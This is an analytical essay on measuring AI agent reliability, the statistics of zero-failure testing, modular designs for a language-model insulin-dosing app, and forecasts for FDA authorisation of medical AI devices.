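A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, because a company can plan around a task that an agent never completes. The team also measured whether the agent took similar actions in a similar order, and whether its costs were stable.

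The robustness score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The changes were reworded instructions, new data formats, and deliberate faults in the agent's tools. The predictability scores compare the agent's results with the confidence it reported after each task. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches its success rate. Discrimination is how often the agent gives a success higher confidence than a failure, and random confidence ratings would score 0.5. Safety was scored separately so that a good average could not hide a rare disaster.

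The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models released over 18 months. The final version covers 15 models over 24 months and reaches the same conclusion. Accuracy rose steadily on both of its benchmarks. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and barely on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but outcome consistency remained low. Most models handled tool failures well, but some became less accurate when someone merely reworded the request.

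In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the most accurate agent succeeds 80.0% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.85, which means that its five runs disagreed on roughly 16% to 23% of tasks. Its discrimination, which measures how well its confidence separates successes from failures, is 0.54, barely better than guessing. If a hospital used this agent and sent the 20% of cases with the lowest confidence to a doctor, the doctor would see only slightly more than 20% of the agent's failures.

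The tracker gives some support to the view that better models become more reliable. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability correlate at about 0.9. But each additional 10 points of accuracy is associated with an increase of less than 0.03 in reliability, and about three quarters of that increase comes from predictability.

Other recent results are more favourable. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that newer models solve tasks within their reach more often in repeated runs. This held on every benchmark except HealthBench, the medical one. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), the most accurate agent at reproducing published research was also the most consistent. The results disagree partly because Rabanser and colleagues give the highest consistency score to an agent that always fails a task. An agent that improves from never solving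 a task to usually solving it therefore scores lower on their measure.

Reliable use is also more likely in short, narrow tasks, such as recording three facts from a patient, than in managing a whole illness, because accuracy can fall as a task goes on. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long tasks to 0.44 in the last third.

These tests can't show whether an agent is ready for dangerous work. Five runs of each task can reveal that an agent is erratic, but they can't distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000.

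### How many clean trials does proof take?

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the first three rows of this table:

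| To show a failure rate below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

Small tests can easily miss rare failures. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a model that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark with 313 prompts.

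A product has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. After a single failure, the developer could still show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, but would need about 47,000 trials in total.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that robot trials may share equipment or operators. Similarly, 100 messages from each of 300 patients are not 30,000 independent trials. If errors depended entirely on a patient's accent, the company would have only 300 independent trials, enough to show an error rate below 1 in 100.

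### A worked example with insulin

Suppose a company wants to show that its app gives a dangerous insulin dose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. If the language model chooses the dose, the company needs about 30,000 conversations without a dangerous dose, and an expert has to judge the dose in each one. At two minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours.

In a modular version, the model only records the patient's facts, and ordinary software calculates the dose. If the software accepts 361 possible glucose averages, 100 current doses and four symptom codes, there are 144,400 combinations. For a given treatment plan, a computer can check the result for each one against the doctor's rule. The dosing software then needs no statistical trials, though engineers still have to confirm that they wrote down the right rule.

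Only the model's reading of patient statements still needs trials. Each trial is much cheaper because testers can collect messages whose correct facts they already know, and a program can mark the model's answers by exact comparison. But if any misreading could cause a dangerous dose, the company still needs 30,000 readings without an error.

A separate safeguard could reduce the number of test readings needed. Suppose the app reads the facts back and asks the patient to confirm them. If patients miss at most one misreading in ten, the model can misread up to one message in 1,000 and still meet the target. To be 95% confident that both limits hold, the company could test each at 97.5%. It would need about 3,700 readings without an error, plus 36 misreadings that patients all caught.

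Getting the 36 misreadings is the hard part. A model that reads 3,700 messages correctly produces none, so the company has to plant them, and patients may notice planted errors more easily than natural ones. The company also can't assume that the model and the patient make mistakes independently. Without that assumption, according to *R-BED*, two safeguards may fail together as often as the better one fails alone. If each fails once in 100 cases, both could fail together once in 100 cases instead of once in 10,000.

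### What the split leaves untested

A correct calculator gives a wrong dose when its inputs are wrong. A patient might say, "It was 152. No, sorry, that was yesterday." If the model records 152 as today's value, the calculator will apply the doctor's rule correctly to the wrong number. The reading trials would reveal this fault only if they included such corrections.

The software can't account for facts it has no field for, such as a skipped dinner or a new medicine. The doctor may also have entered the wrong maximum dose. Even if the calculation is correct, the model could still give the patient the wrong number, so it is safer for ordinary software to insert the dose into a fixed sentence.

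If no doctor has chosen the calculation beforehand, the system must also choose the right one. In Wang and colleagues' calculation tasks, the model Gemma4-26B scored between 0.37 and 0.47 out of 1 for choosing calculators in four of the harnesses.

A company therefore needs some trials of the whole device with real users, even after it has tested each part. It can run fewer trials if it is mainly looking for common faults that the component tests missed. A trial of 3,000 independent patients with no failures would show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but could not confirm the 1 in 10,000 target for the whole device.

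### What happens when the model changes

An update to the language model doesn't affect the proof about the dosing software, but the reading trials tested only the old model. The company can run both models on the same recorded messages and have people look first at the answers that differ. It also needs to test the new model on new messages, because developers may have adjusted it to pass the old set. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that developers may tune a system to pass a zero-failure test.

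The FDA requires UpDoc's updated software to pass every automated test under its change control plan. Deterministic software that passes a test will pass it again, but a language model may not, so 300 passed tests only show that its failure rate is below 1 in 100.

Fixed software can make the choice of model matter much less. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) had agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. When fixed software handled retries, duplicates and submission, seven different models submitted identical files. A script with no language model scored 96.8, against 97.5 for two leading models. When the models handled these steps themselves, accuracy ranged from zero for two weaker models to 0.974 for Claude Fable 5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

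The result applies to a job that left the model almost nothing to decide. In the insulin app, the model still supplies the facts, so replacing it remains risky. The more a modular design leaves to the model, the more testing the company has to repeat after each update.

### Could better models make the restrictions unnecessary?

One argument for using a single model is that restrictions can do harm. Fixed rules don't cover situations the designers didn't foresee. A patient who has been vomiting and has eaten nothing may need less insulin, but a system without a rule for that situation can only lock or carry on as usual. A capable model could use the whole conversation. A restricted system also sends more cases to doctors, and some patients will wait months for an appointment. As models become more accurate, the rules could eventually do more harm through errors and delays than they prevent.

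Supporters can also point to Waymo, which built its safety record by driving its cars millions of miles, without proving that each part was safe. A health company could likewise compare a single model with ordinary care in a large trial.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that developers will keep moving to harder tasks. Two models with the same accuracy can also need different safeguards. If a model always fails on the same kinds of case, a hospital can give those cases to a doctor, but it can't do this if the failures are unpredictable.

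Under the rule of three, the number of clean trials a company needs depends on the failure rate it wants to prove, so a better model is more likely to pass but doesn't need fewer trials. The company also has to repeat the trials when it replaces the model, while its proof about a fixed rule remains valid.

These replies are strongest for insulin, where a short rule works well, and weaker where the rule often fails. Suppose a fixed protocol seriously harms one patient in 2,000 because it ignores important facts. About 6,000 trials without a serious harm would be enough to show that a single model does less harm, if the harms are equally serious. Restrictions should therefore disappear first from work that no simple rule handles well, provided that someone runs the comparison, so they may disappear from therapy before they disappear from insulin dosing.

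### Forecasts for three kinds of use

The three forecasts below concern FDA authorisation in the United States. The probabilities are judgments, and each covers the whole period up to the end of the year shown.

| Use | Event | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model around a fixed protocol | At least three companies besides UpDoc have an authorised device in which a language model talks with patients and fixed software makes the treatment decision | 45% | 75% | 90% |
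| Model advising a professional | The FDA authorises a device whose language model recommends a diagnosis or treatment for a particular patient to a clinician | 35% | 60% | 85% |
| Model deciding alone | The FDA authorises a device whose language model starts, stops or changes a prescription treatment without a clinician's approval or a fixed rule | 4% | 12% | 40% |

The first event needs no new capability. In the table of stages, building, validation and review take 19 months for a modular device, so a company that began when UpDoc announced its clearance in June 2026 would finish in January 2028. Some competitors probably started earlier, and a newcomer could name UpDoc as its predicate. The main uncertainty is how many companies want to sell such a narrow product.

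For advice to professionals, the 60% is the product of an 80% chance that a company applies with good evidence in time and a 75% chance that the FDA then authorises the device by the end of 2028. A clinician can catch the model's errors, so it doesn't need to be as reliable as it would if used alone. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be a useful assistant. But a tired doctor may accept the model's advice without checking it, and so repeat its mistakes. The FDA also hasn't said how much evidence it wants. Covington notes that the discussion paper doesn't match its risk grid to particular tests or to the agency's existing device classes.

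A model that decides alone faces the longest delay, with building, validation and review taking 34 months in the table. ARPA-H chose UpDoc for its heart-failure project in September 2026, so a similar schedule would end in July 2029. The 12% forecast for 2028 multiplies a 40% chance of a suitable application in time by a 30% chance of authorisation after that. The FDA's authority is also uncertain. *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, a Law360 article, reports that some legal experts are concerned about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. The FDA left open whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

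The forecast for a particular job depends heavily on the system's design. A system that adjusts insulin with a fixed rule received clearance in 2025. If the language model chose the dose instead, the same job would fall in the bottom row, with a 12% chance by the end of 2028.

If general capability advanced a year sooner than expected, the forecast for the first use would barely change, and the second might rise by a few points. The 2030 forecast for a model deciding alone might rise only from 40% to about 50%, because patients and regulators would still set much of the schedule.

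The definitions matter because other programmes already allow some of these uses. Utah's automated prescription renewals, for example, fall under state rules and don't change the treatment. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way", despite UpDoc's announcement in June. Since the FDA's documents may not mention a language model, a forecaster should decide in advance whether a company's own statement is enough evidence that a device uses one.

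#### Finance and transport

Banks don't usually need a regulator to authorise each AI product, so adoption is a better event to forecast than approval. Many banking mistakes can also be reversed. If fixed software limits refunds to $50 and an agent gives a wrong refund once in 1,000 cases, the average loss is at most five cents per case. A bank could accept that error rate long before a hospital could accept it for insulin. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that institutions set a minimum result for each measure before testing and don't combine the measures into one score, because a combined score could hide frequent breaches of policy behind good average accuracy.

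Learned driving systems already make decisions without a human driver in several American cities, though a separate component checks Waymo's path. A model deciding alone is much further off in aviation. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, which no manufacturer can fly before certification. Until engineers can prove much more about large networks, runtime assurance with a simple monitor and backup may be the only practical way to certify an aircraft that a language model helps to fly.

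### What should move these forecasts?

The table lists events that forecasters could observe, with a rough new probability for the end of 2028 after each.

| Use | Event that should raise the forecast | Event that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol, now 75% | The FDA clears a second company's device with UpDoc as the predicate: 90% | A recall follows harmful doses based on misread facts: 50% |
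| Advice to a professional, now 60% | Draft FDA guidance states the evidence needed at each level of risk: 75% | The FDA asks for a separate randomised trial for every use: 35% |
| Deciding alone, now 12% | By the end of 2027, a prospective trial begins in which the model itself chooses heart-failure treatment: 25% | The project gives all its main treatment decisions to fixed rules: 6% |

A change control plan that let a company replace its language model would be especially informative, because the FDA would have to decide which tests are enough for a new model, and other companies could then follow the same procedure. Such a plan should raise the first two forecasts, and the third slightly.

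When a model decides alone, the most useful score to watch is discrimination, which measures how well the model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. A rise from near 0.5 to above 0.9 on open-ended tasks would mean that a system could refer most of the tasks it is likely to fail to a person. Higher accuracy without better discrimination should change the forecast less.

Published results from Utah would also help, particularly if they included every serious error and the number of renewals. If 30,000 independent renewals produced no serious errors, the rule of three would put the serious error rate for that kind of decision below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Insurers' terms could provide evidence about liability before any court rules on it. If insurers covered autonomous prescribing at about the same price as a doctor's work, hospitals would have one less reason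 to wait.
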